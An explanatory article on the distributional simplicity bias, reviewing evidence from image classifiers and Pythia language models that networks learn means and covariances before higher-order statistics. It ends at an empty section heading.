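# Predicting what a neural network will learn from the statistics of its training data

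## Low-order and higher-order statistics, and what it means to learn them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets from examples. During training, networks tend to learn simple statistical features of the examples, such as the average brightness of each pixel in a class of images, before more complex ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt named this tendency the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023). If it holds widely, some of what a network will learn might be predictable from the data alone, before training. How much is predictable depends on what we mean by a statistic, by learning it, and by predicting the result.

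### How training works

Training has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is a formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output and leaves the weights θ open. The data are examples, often inputs paired with correct answers. The task supplies a loss L(θ), a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the correct answers. The learning rule is usually some form of gradient descent. It starts from random weights and repeats one update:

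θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing ∇L over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The image networks studied in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) went through 65,536 updates, each using 128 images. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can test each copy as if training had stopped there.

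Simon and colleagues point out that whoever trains a network can record every weight and gradient. The outcome is still hard to predict because the ingredients of training interact in complicated ways and nobody has a simple description of real data. Low-order statistics are a first attempt at such a description.

### Moments and cumulants

Write an input as a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_d. For an image these are the brightness values of the pixels. A statistic of order k is the average, over the data, of a product of k of these numbers, and the usual word for such an average is a moment. With E for "average over the data", the order-1 statistics are the means E[xᵢ]. The order-2 statistics are the averages E[xᵢxⱼ], which people mostly quote as covariances:

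Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ]

A positive covariance means that the two pixels tend to be bright together, and a negative covariance means that one tends to be bright when the other is dark. Statistics of order 3 and above are higher-order. The number of statistics grows quickly with the order. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 means, 307,720 distinct products of two pixels and more than 80 million products of three.

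The subtraction in the covariance formula has a purpose. Two unrelated pixels that are each white half of the time are both white a quarter of the time, so E[x₁x₂] is 1/4 although neither has anything to do with the other. The covariance removes that part and comes out as zero. Cumulants extend the idea to every order: the cumulant of order k is what remains of an order-k statistic after one takes out everything that the lower orders already imply. At order 3 the formula is

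κᵢⱼₖ = E[xᵢxⱼxₖ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼxₖ] − E[xⱼ]E[xᵢxₖ] − E[xₖ]E[xᵢxⱼ] + 2E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ]E[xₖ]

which equals the third central moment, the average product of the three pixels after subtracting each one's mean. From order 4 on, central moments and cumulants differ. A pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has variance 1/4 and a fourth central moment of 1/16. The part that the variance implies is three times its square, 3/16, so the fourth cumulant is −1/8. For a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, the same subtraction leaves exactly zero, and so do the corresponding subtractions at all other orders above 2. Means and covariances therefore describe a Gaussian completely.

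### Two pixels, then three

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white). Class A contains the patterns 00 and 11, and class B contains 01 and 10, with the two patterns in each class equally common. Each pixel is white half of the time in either class, so both classes have means (1/2, 1/2), and the means can't be used to tell them apart. The product x₁x₂ is 1 for 11 and 0 for every other pattern, so it averages 1/2 in class A and 0 in class B. Subtracting the product of the means, 1/2 × 1/2, gives a covariance of +1/4 in class A and −1/4 in class B.

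A third pixel gives eight possible patterns, which we can sort into two classes by parity, that is, by whether the number of white pixels is even or odd. Each pixel is again white half of the time in both classes. Within each class, any two pixels take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once each, so all the covariances between pixels are zero. The classes differ only at order 3, where the product of the three pixels, after subtracting 1/2 from each, is −1/8 for every even pattern and +1/8 for every odd pattern.

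| Class | Patterns | Mean of each pixel | Covariance of each pair | Third central moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00, 11 | 1/2 | +1/4 | not applicable |
| B | 01, 10 | 1/2 | −1/4 | not applicable |
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Odd | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 1/2 | 0 | +1/8 |

Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of single pixels and products of two pixels. Its average score over a class depends only on that class's order-1 and order-2 statistics, so the average is the same for the even and odd patterns. The score therefore cannot be positive on all of one class and negative on all of the other. No choice of weights makes the classifier fully correct unless the score also includes a term in x₁x₂x₃.

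Parity is an extreme case. Low orders can still be useful when the rule behind the data is complicated. In the even class, the third pixel is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two, meaning it is white when exactly one of them is white. Add a fourth pixel that is the XOR of the second and third. It always equals the first pixel, so two rules of order 3 have produced a perfect correlation of order 2. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) extends this construction to N binary units tied together by such rules, and shows that a description using only pairs can have an error of 1/(N − 2). So one has to measure the order at which two classes differ rather than infer it from the rule that generated them.

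Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, measured such statistics in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They converted the images to pure black and white and computed how often two pixels a fixed shift apart are both white, then how often three are. Sevens and fours differ more clearly in the three-pixel frequencies than in the two-pixel ones. They judged this by inspecting plots of the data, and they say that whether a network uses the difference is a further question.

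### Keeping some statistics and erasing the rest

A test of whether a network relies on covariances would ideally use data with the right covariances and no other structure, but many distributions share the same covariances. *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows that fixing all pairwise frequencies of three binary pixels leaves exactly one quantity free. In the parity example, this quantity is a number δ between −1/8 and +1/8, where each even pattern has probability 1/8 + δ and each odd pattern has probability 1/8 − δ. Setting δ to +1/8 gives the even class, and setting it to −1/8 gives the odd class. The means and covariances are the same for every value of δ in this range.

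Among all distributions that match the chosen statistics, the principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the highest entropy, which has no regularity beyond what those statistics force on it. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how random a distribution is. In the example, the selected distribution is δ = 0, where all eight patterns are equally likely and the entropy is 3 bits. Each parity class has only 2 bits. *Network information and connected correlations* uses this drop in entropy to measure how much structure there is at each order, and for the XOR of two random bits it finds one bit at order 3 and none at order 2. If the even and odd classes are replaced by their order-2 maximum-entropy versions, they become identical, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The same replacement leaves classes A and B unchanged, because the means and covariance of two binary pixels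 fully determine their distribution.

For inputs that can take any real value, the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and covariance is the Gaussian. An experimenter can therefore fit a Gaussian to each class of images and sample from it to obtain a dataset that keeps the first- and second-order statistics but loses the higher-order ones. Real pixel values lie in a bounded range, and Gaussian samples often fall outside it, so a network might react to the impossible values rather than to the missing structure. Belrose and colleagues therefore also generated maximum-entropy samples confined to the permitted range. They extended the method to text by proving that the frequencies of short runs of words or word pieces are also moments.

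Erasing a dataset's higher-order statistics can still leave non-zero cumulants at those orders. Refinetti and colleagues would have liked datasets whose cumulants stop at order 3, 4, or any other chosen order, but a theorem shows that any distribution with a non-zero cumulant above order 2 has infinitely many. A maximum-entropy dataset that matches order 3 therefore still has higher-order cumulants, which are determined by the matching.

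The Fourier transform offers another way to separate the orders. It writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). When the statistics of a set of images do not change as the images are shifted, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and the phases carry the higher-order ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) illustrates this by combining the phases of a photograph of a bird with the amplitudes of a photograph of a snake. The result looks like a noisy bird, so most of what makes the bird recognisable to a person evidently lies in statistics above order 2.

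### Three senses of "learned"

Statistics such as covariance describe a collection of examples, but a classifier processes each image separately. Saying that a network has learned the covariances of its data is therefore shorthand for any of at least three claims.

Learning a statistic can mean becoming sensitive to it. For example, a network is sensitive to covariances if changing them, while leaving the images otherwise as intact as possible, changes its outputs. Belrose and colleagues test this by what they call grafting, which alters images of one class so that their means and covariances match those of another. They then count how often the network assigns the altered images to the second class.

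Learning the low-order statistics can also mean that the network needs nothing beyond them. The test is to remove the higher-order statistics by using maximum-entropy samples. If the network is as accurate on these samples as on real images, it gained no accuracy from the orders that the samples lack.

A network can pass either test and fail the other. A classifier that uses only average brightness does equally well on Gaussian copies of its data, so it passes the deletion test at order 2, but changing the covariances would not affect its output. A classifier that combines covariances with fine detail responds to the graft but fails the deletion test. This is why Belrose and colleagues expect a network that uses statistics up to order k to meet both criteria. Both results apply only to the checkpoint tested. In their image experiments, sensitivity to low-order statistics rose early in training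 and fell later, so by the end a network may no longer use the statistics it learned first.

In the remaining sense, a network has learned a statistic if it represents that statistic internally. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the objects' internal vectors, but replacing those vectors with ones from another run no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. Probes can therefore recover information the network doesn't use and miss information it does, so finding a covariance with a probe establishes neither sensitivity nor sufficiency.

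### Four things one might forecast

"Predicting what a network will learn" is just as ambiguous. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set the aim of predicting what a model will be like from how it will be trained, ideally before training starts and at the latest while it is under way. The property predicted might be the order of learning, the error reached, the model's behaviour, or its values or goals. Evidence about one of these does not transfer to the others. For example, two networks may learn the same statistics in the same order but end with different errors, or reach the same error but respond differently to inputs unlike any in the training data.

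A forecast of the order of learning predicts which features of the data a network will start to use at each stage of training. The distributional simplicity bias and spectral bias are both claims about this order. Spectral bias is the tendency to fit slowly varying parts of the target function before rapidly varying ones, so it concerns functions rather than data statistics. Biderman and colleagues warn that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

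The error a network reaches is its loss on new examples after a given amount of training. Laboratories already forecast this loss routinely by fitting curves to smaller runs and extrapolating, and Biderman and colleagues judge the forecasts reasonably accurate for large models. Deriving the curves from measured properties of the data, rather than from earlier training runs, is harder.

Behaviour here means how often a model acts in a given way on given prompts. Even a very simple statistic of the training data can fail to determine it. Suppose the developer of an image generator wants women to appear in pictures of each profession as often as they work in it. Training on images with exactly those proportions does not produce this result, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. More broadly, the evidence linking data statistics to what finished models can do is largely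 correlational. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the strongest evidence would come from altering the training data, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because of the cost.

A value or goal is a disposition that steers a model's choices toward some outcome across varied and new situations. If a model answers 99 of 100 test questions honestly, the test has measured a tendency on those questions. Saying that the model values honesty is a much stronger claim, because it also covers cases outside the test, including ones where a false answer would better serve some other objective. A forecast of the model's values from its training data would have to get those cases right too.

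## Evidence from images that simple statistics are learned first

Refinetti and colleagues conjecture a distributional simplicity bias (DSB), meaning that any classifier trained with SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". For example, a network learning to tell cats from ships would first use the difference between the average cat picture and the average ship picture, then the covariances between pixels in each class, and finally higher-order statistics.

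The wording covers every architecture and every classification task, far more than anyone has tested. Refinetti and colleagues studied a one-neuron model simple enough to analyse mathematically, but otherwise worked with small colour photographs. Much of the later evidence comes from similar images.

### How the DSB differs from older simplicity biases

Researchers had described simplicity biases in neural networks well before 2023, mostly as claims about the function a network computes. One example is spectral bias. If a network is trained to reproduce a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, using points spaced evenly along the horizontal axis, it usually fits the wave first and the ripple later. The inputs are positions on the axis, and their mean and variance are the same whether the network is fitting the wave or the ripple, so the order of the input statistics can't explain why it fits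 the wave first.

A related claim is that networks learn simple functions first, starting out as nearly linear classifiers and becoming more non-linear with training. This often happens alongside the DSB, but neither implies the other. The one-neuron model of Refinetti and colleagues can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. During training, the direction of that boundary depends at first on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order cumulants, so the model comes to use more complex statistics without its function becoming more complex. Conversely, a network may need a non-linear function even when the data contain nothing above order 2, because the best boundary between two Gaussian classes with different covariances is usually curved.

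Networks may also pass through a stage that involves no input statistics. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), they begin by matching how often each answer occurs, whatever the input. If ten classes are equally common, a network at that stage gives each a probability of one tenth, and its accuracy is no better than chance.

### Training on imitations of the data

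Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Refinetti and colleagues built several imitations of it, which they call clones. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on the real photographs and on each clone, starting from the same weights every time. They tested every network on real photographs not used in training. If a network trained on a clone does as well on these as the one trained on the real photographs, then whatever the clone lacks has not yet contributed to accuracy.

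| Clone | Source of the images | What the images preserve | Steps for which accuracy matches normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Random draws from one Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| WGAN images | Ten image generators, one per class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a pre-trained classifier | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

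Each step used 128 images, so means and covariances were enough for only the first 6,400 images or so.

This argument depends on the quality of the clones. A WGAN (Wasserstein generative adversarial network) learns to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. Refinetti and colleagues first tried ordinary adversarial networks, whose images looked good but had the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means. With the WGAN, the means and covariances were both close to those of the photographs. The WGAN images are still imperfect, since a ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on real photographs put only 80% of the WGAN images in the intended class. The cifar5m images are better. A ResNet18 reaches 95% accuracy on real photographs when trained on real photographs, and 89% when trained on cifar5m.

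Only the Gaussian mixture stops at a known order, and the other two clones differ from each other by an unknown amount at every order above 2, so the three clones do not correspond to orders 2, 3 and 4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks use means and covariances before higher-order statistics, but weaker evidence about the sequence after that. Refinetti and colleagues also infer from the accuracy curves that when the network first goes beyond the Gaussian mixture, it probably uses only part of the higher-order structure. The third- and fourth-order cumulants of the WGAN images probably differ from those of the photographs, so if the network had begun to use all of them at that stage, the WGAN curve should have separated from the normal one soon afterwards. The two curves stayed together for much longer.

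The network's initial weights could also explain why a Gaussian mixture works for a while. Sums of many pixels with random, independent weights tend towards a bell curve, by the central limit theorem, so a newly initialised network might be unable to detect statistics beyond order 2. To check this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The pretrained network's weights were large and strongly correlated, and it learned faster but went through the same sequence.

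Training on the Gaussian clone might also stop matching normal training because each class contains distinct groups of images, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues merged the ten classes into two and trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on one clone with a Gaussian for each merged class and on another with a Gaussian for each original class. Both clones matched normal training for the same number of steps, which suggests that the curves separated because the network had started to learn from higher-order cumulants.

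The sequence also appeared in a two-layer network, in DenseNet121 (a deeper convolutional network) and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same sequence in networks that learn to remove noise from images.

The results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are less clear. The Gaussian clone matched normal training at first for the two-layer network and LeNet, but the deeper networks diverged from it very early. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images can describe variation in at most 499 directions, while each colour channel has 1,024 pixels, so the clone may be a poor copy even at order 2. Deep networks may also start learning higher-order statistics sooner when they have many similar classes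 to separate. Refinetti and colleagues left the question open until someone builds better clones.

### Testing ordinary networks on altered images

Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, since two networks can get the same share of photographs right in different ways. Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training networks only on real images and testing them throughout training on altered or artificial ones. This shows what an ordinary network responds to at each stage.

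In the grafting test, the difficulty is to change the means and covariances of a set of images while leaving the images otherwise as they were. Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For a single pixel the rule is

T(x) = (σ_B / σ_A)(x − μ_A) + μ_B

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the pixel in the original class, and μ_B and σ_B are those in the target class. If the pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 among airplanes, and mean 150 and standard deviation 40 among birds, an airplane pixel of 110 becomes 170. It was half a standard deviation above the airplane mean, and it is now half a standard deviation above the bird mean. For a whole image, a matrix takes the place of the ratio σ_B / σ_A:

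T(x) = M(x − μ_A) + μ_B, with M = Σ_A^(−1/2) (Σ_A^(1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_A^(−1/2)

Here Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The transformed images have exactly the mean and covariance of the target class, and no other map achieves this with a smaller average squared change. The map also alters the higher-order cumulants, because it stretches the pixel values, but a person can often still see what the original image showed. When Belrose and colleagues edited an image of a Pekinese dog by matching only the distribution of each separate pixel to that of the goldfish class, the grass became a little darker and the fur slightly red.

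With ten classes, guessing would assign 10% of the edited images to the target class, and a good classifier that ignored the edit would assign far fewer, because it would still assign most of them to their original class. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, assigned over 40% of the images with grafted means and covariances to the target class after 2¹⁰ (1,024) steps. For edits to individual pixels, the effect was strongest at around 2⁹ (512) steps. Even at the peak, more than half of the edited images may have gone to other classes, so the network was not relying on means and covariances alone. But it relied on them heavily, even though the rest of each image still matched the original class.

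The sequence carries over between the two experiments, but these step numbers are not comparable with the 50 steps of the clone experiment. Belrose and colleagues used a different optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so the network was still learning at reduced speed when the peak came at 1,024 steps.

For the deletion test, Belrose and colleagues needed maximum-entropy samples at several orders. At order 1, they drew every pixel independently from its own distribution in the class. At order 2, they used both Gaussian samples and samples confined to the permitted range of pixel values. No formula exists for the confined version, so they adjusted the pixels of a set of artificial images step by step, bringing the statistics closer to the target while keeping the estimated entropy as high as possible.

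Accuracy on the order-1 samples peaked first and at a lower level than accuracy on the order-2 samples, as the DSB predicts. On some datasets, certain networks did better early in training on images of independent random pixels, which look like coloured noise to a person, than on real photographs. Presumably this is because the random images contain the class averages without the variation in pose and background that the network cannot yet handle.

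Belrose and colleagues extended the confined samples to order 3, but going further would be hard. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, the table of all third-order statistics would take up nearly eight terabytes, so they had to match it in slices, which took 36 hours on one graphics processor. This is partly why there is little evidence about the sequence above order 2.

The networks later became much less sensitive to low-order statistics. By the end of training, their accuracy on the grafted and artificial images had often fallen below 10%.

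Model size had remarkably little effect on these curves. Belrose and colleagues compared five sizes of ConvNeXt V2 and similar sizes of Swin V2, a transformer for images, and the curves nearly coincided. All of these networks are small by present standards, the largest Swin having 49 million weights, so the result says nothing direct about models thousands of times larger. The type of data mattered more:

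- On MNIST, the handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, small pictures of clothing, the late loss of accuracy was slight. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the artificial images themselves. Digits sampled from means and covariances alone are clearly recognisable, so a fully trained network has little reason to reject them.
- On Street View House Numbers, photographs of digits on buildings, no network ever did better than chance on order-1 samples. The digits come in so many colours and fonts, and on so many backgrounds, that the average image probably gives little away about the class.
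- On CIFARNet, a set of 200,000 larger photographs that Belrose and colleagues assembled, the curves resembled those for CIFAR-10, but accuracy on order-2 samples peaked at a lower level. They suggest that networks may move on to higher orders faster when images have more pixels.

### Amplitudes before phases

In the most recent test, from May 2026, Ricci and colleagues use the Fourier transform to separate images into amplitudes, which capture pairwise correlations, and phases, which capture higher-order structure. Edges depend on the phases, because a sharp jump in brightness appears only where waves of many frequencies line up.

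Close-up photographs of fabric suit this method because the split requires patches to be statistically alike, as patches of cotton are. Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They tested it on ordinary patches and on hybrids, which combined the amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. A network that used only amplitudes would classify a hybrid by its amplitudes and do equally well on both sets. The network did equally well on both when it first began to improve. Later it did worse on the hybrids than on the ordinary patches, so by then it was using phases too.

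This sequence is different from a preference for low frequencies. Every wave in an image has an amplitude and a phase, whatever its frequency, and the experiment compares the two across all frequencies together. The sequence also differs from human vision, which depends mainly on phases. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) describes an earlier finding that convolutional networks depend on amplitudes more than people do.

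Ricci and colleagues then altered the training images. When they set all amplitudes to one, so that only the phases could distinguish cotton from lace, the network took considerably longer to start learning. When they instead gave the lace patches the amplitudes of the cotton patches, the classes again differed only in phase, but the amplitudes kept their natural profile, in which slow waves are strong and fast ones weak. The network learned much faster than with flat amplitudes. The same contrast appeared in a ResNet18 trained on ten broad classes from ImageNet, and in one trained on CIFAR-100.

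Low-order statistics can thus affect learning in two ways. If they differ between classes, the network can use them to tell the classes apart. They can also determine how quickly the network finds higher-order differences, even when they are identical in both classes. The DSB as Refinetti and colleagues worded it covers only the first effect. A prediction of when a network will start to use edges would need to account for both.

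### Is the bias in the network or in the data?

In their 2026 position paper on training dynamics, Biderman and colleagues point out a weakness shared by all of these experiments on real images. Networks may simply learn whichever patterns occur disproportionately often, and most patterns in the data may happen to be ones that low-order statistics can describe, either because of nature or because of how people collect data. In that case, a network would have no preference for low orders themselves, and it would learn intricate patterns first if those were the common ones in its training data.

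The clone and grafting experiments cannot rule this out, because they establish the sequence on natural images, where class averages and covariances are useful, and both explanations predict that sequence. The house number results cannot rule it out either. The missing first stage there shows that networks skip a statistic that carries no information about the class, which either explanation would predict.

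Some evidence suggests that the training data determines which frequencies a network learns first. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) used artificial datasets in which different frequency bands distinguished the classes. What the networks learned first depended on which frequencies were most distinctive, whether low or high. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures rely on low frequencies, but can learn from high ones once the low ones have been removed from the training images. Both results count against a fixed preference for low frequencies in images. They are much weaker evidence against the distributional simplicity bias (DSB), because the average strength of a wave is an order-2 statistic at any frequency. A network that learned a distinctive high-frequency amplitude first would still be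 starting with pairwise correlations.

A better test gives the network two patterns that are equally common and equally reliable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a dataset that Shah and colleagues used for this in 2020. Each example in one class showed a handwritten 0 next to a car, and each example in the other showed a handwritten 1 next to a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. All the networks relied on the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference to their predictions, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this. Frequency can't explain the result, since digits and vehicles appeared equally often.

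The experiment shows which pattern a network relies on, but a network can also represent patterns it doesn't rely on. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds signs in the weights that networks do learn the vehicles, even though their answers don't depend on them. The experiment also compares easy images with hard ones, and a 0 differs from a 1 in many ways besides the order of the statistics involved. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that most tests of this kind use features that redundantly serve a single task. A network that already gets the right answer from the digit gains little from using the vehicle, however easily it might have learned to.

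The clearest evidence for a bias in the learning procedure is mathematical. Ricci and colleagues analysed a single neuron that has to tell random noise from inputs with one altered phase. The two classes have the same means and covariances, and differ only in statistics of order 4 and above. With flat amplitudes, SGD needs on the order of N³ examples to find the difference, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. In comparable problems where the classes differ at order 2, the number of examples grows only about as fast as N. Every input in the altered class carries the altered phase, so rarity can't explain why it is slow to learn in this model.

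However, a bias in the learning procedure may differ between networks. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes artificial data in which the classes differed both in their means along one direction and in a non-linear pattern along two others. The difference in means was enough for perfect accuracy, and networks used it when it lay along a direction that their architecture favoured. As the match got worse, they relied increasingly on the non-linear pattern, whereas a simplicity bias would favour the difference in means. This result doesn't show the order in which the networks learned these features, only which ones they relied on after training. It still makes it doubtful that the DSB holds for every parametric model, as conjectured.

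Batterman and Woodward argue that it is a mistake to look for the bias in the network alone. A network that generalises well from real photographs can also memorise photographs with random labels, and it then learns nothing that carries over to new images. The network's own bias is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data. Their argument is about why networks generalise rather than the sequence in which they learn, but similarly, a bias towards low-order statistics leads to early success only where those statistics carry information.

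*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) measures a pattern's usefulness and simplicity on one scale. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to state and leaves half a bit of error per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule needs fewer bits in total, 600 against 1,100. With 10,000 examples, the simple rule needs 5,100 bits and the complex rule only 2,000. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks changed from simple to complex features in the same sequence as an ideal compressor. If this account is right, usefulness and simplicity trade off against each other, and the question is how much more useful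 a pattern must be to overtake a simpler one.

Nobody seems to have measured that rate of exchange for the order of a statistic, but it could be done with the tools in *Sometimes less is more* (2026). The paper uses parity features, whose order an experimenter can set exactly, and separates order from predictivity, the share of examples in which a feature agrees with the label. For example, an experimenter could generate random inputs whose entries are +1 or −1, and choose the labels so that the product of two entries agrees with the label in 90% of examples, as does the product of four other entries. The average of each product is then +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. The two patterns are equally common and reliable, and differ only in order.

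If only frequency and usefulness matter, a network should start to use both products at about the same time, but if it favours low orders, it should use the pair first. Lowering the agreement of the pair to 80%, 70% and so on would show when the network starts to use the product of four first instead. For real images, one could select pairs of classes that amplitudes alone and phases alone separate equally well, and repeat the test with hybrids. The two explanations give the same prediction for ordinary photographs, so the answer matters most for data whose common and reliable patterns are of high order.

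## Language models: from word frequencies to longer contexts

A language model is a network that predicts text, usually by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its training data are symbols rather than brightness values, so it isn't obvious what the mean or covariance of a text would be. But Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of words and groups of words are also moments, so one can look for the distributional simplicity bias in text too.

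### Word frequencies as moments

The usual way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Suppose the vocabulary is "dogs", "cats", "bark" and "sleep", in that order. Then "dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and "bark" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A text of two words has eight coordinates, x₁ to x₈, four for each position. Here is a corpus of four such texts:

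| Text | One-hot coordinates | x₁ ("dogs" first) | x₇ ("bark" second) | x₁x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bark | 1000 0010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs bark | 1000 0010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs sleep | 1000 0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cats sleep | 0100 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average of x₁, an order-1 statistic, is the unigram frequency of "dogs" in first position, 3/4. The product x₁x₇ is 1 only when "dogs" comes first and "bark" second, so its average, 1/2, is the frequency of the bigram "dogs bark". The covariance of x₁ and x₇ is 1/2 − 3/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is positive because "bark" follows "dogs" more often than it would if the two words were independent.

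The general proof works the same way. Every coordinate of the one-hot vectors is 0 or 1, so a product of k different coordinates is 1 exactly when k particular tokens appear at k particular positions, and its average is the probability of that event. Raising a coordinate to a higher power doesn't change it, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Every moment of the vectors is therefore an n-gram statistic, and vice versa.

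A network's first layer multiplies each one-hot vector by a matrix to get an embedding, a shorter list of real numbers. This multiplication is linear, so the moments of the embeddings up to order k are weighted sums of one-hot moments up to order k. If two corpora have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k.

In the theorem, "n-gram" has a broader meaning than usual, because the k tokens don't have to be adjacent. The frequency of "the" followed two places later by "dog", with any word in between, is also an order-2 statistic. Patterns with gaps like this are called skip-grams, and ordinary bigrams are only a small part of the order-2 statistics. Belrose and colleagues left skip-grams out of their experiments because they would have taken too much memory. Even without them, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different bigrams.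 Finding that models learn bigrams before trigrams therefore doesn't quite show that they learn order-2 statistics before order-3 ones.

### Pythia models on artificial text

The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them on a large text collection called the Pile and published checkpoints from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues counted the unigrams and bigrams in the Pile and used the counts to generate two kinds of maximum-entropy text, much as they had done with images for the deletion test. In unigram text, each token is drawn independently according to the overall token frequencies. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. The researchers then measured each checkpoint's loss on 4,096 sequences of about 2,000 tokens.

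The loss here is the average number of bits per byte needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. On average, no predictor can do better than the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text.

On both kinds of text, the loss dropped steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It reached the low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves, and a longer learning-rate warm-up had no consistent effect on their shape.

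The first fall and the rise match what happened with images. A model that predicts tokens by their overall frequency does as well as possible on unigram text. Once it has learned that "of" is usually followed by a noun phrase, it does worse, because unigram text has no grammar.

The second fall had no counterpart in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text, without any change to its weights. For example, the first hundred tokens of a unigram text are enough to tell that word order carries no information, and a model that detects this would go back to predicting by frequency. Its loss should then be lower late in a sequence than near the start.

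They checked this at six checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight model. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. At later checkpoints, it rose over the first few tokens, where artificial text still looks like real text, and then fell over the rest of the sequence.

The timing fits the explanation better for unigram text than for bigram text. On unigram text, the loss declined somewhat along the sequence by step 1,000, and the decline was larger after step 8,000. On bigram text, the decline appeared only after step 8,000, although the overall loss had begun to fall again at around step 1,024, so something else may have contributed to the earlier part of that fall. Belrose and colleagues note that the evidence is only correlational. One could test the explanation by scoring only the first few tokens of each sequence. The model has hardly any context to learn from there, so the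 second fall should be missing if the explanation is right.

If the explanation is right, a model around step 128 predicts by frequency on any text, but by the end of training it does so only when the text is a random string of words. The second fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that the model has returned to an earlier stage on ordinary text. In the smaller models, the loss on artificial text rose again late in training, perhaps because they have less capacity to retain what they learned early.

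The curves for trigram and 4-gram text, which was generated from counts on a subset of the Pile, don't rise. The trigram curve only flattens at about the time when the unigram and bigram curves go up. Text made from longer runs is closer to real text, so presumably much of what a model learns later is still useful on it. There is therefore evidence that models first match unigram and bigram statistics and then move away from them, but these curves don't show whether the same happens with longer runs.

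### Predictions on ordinary sentences

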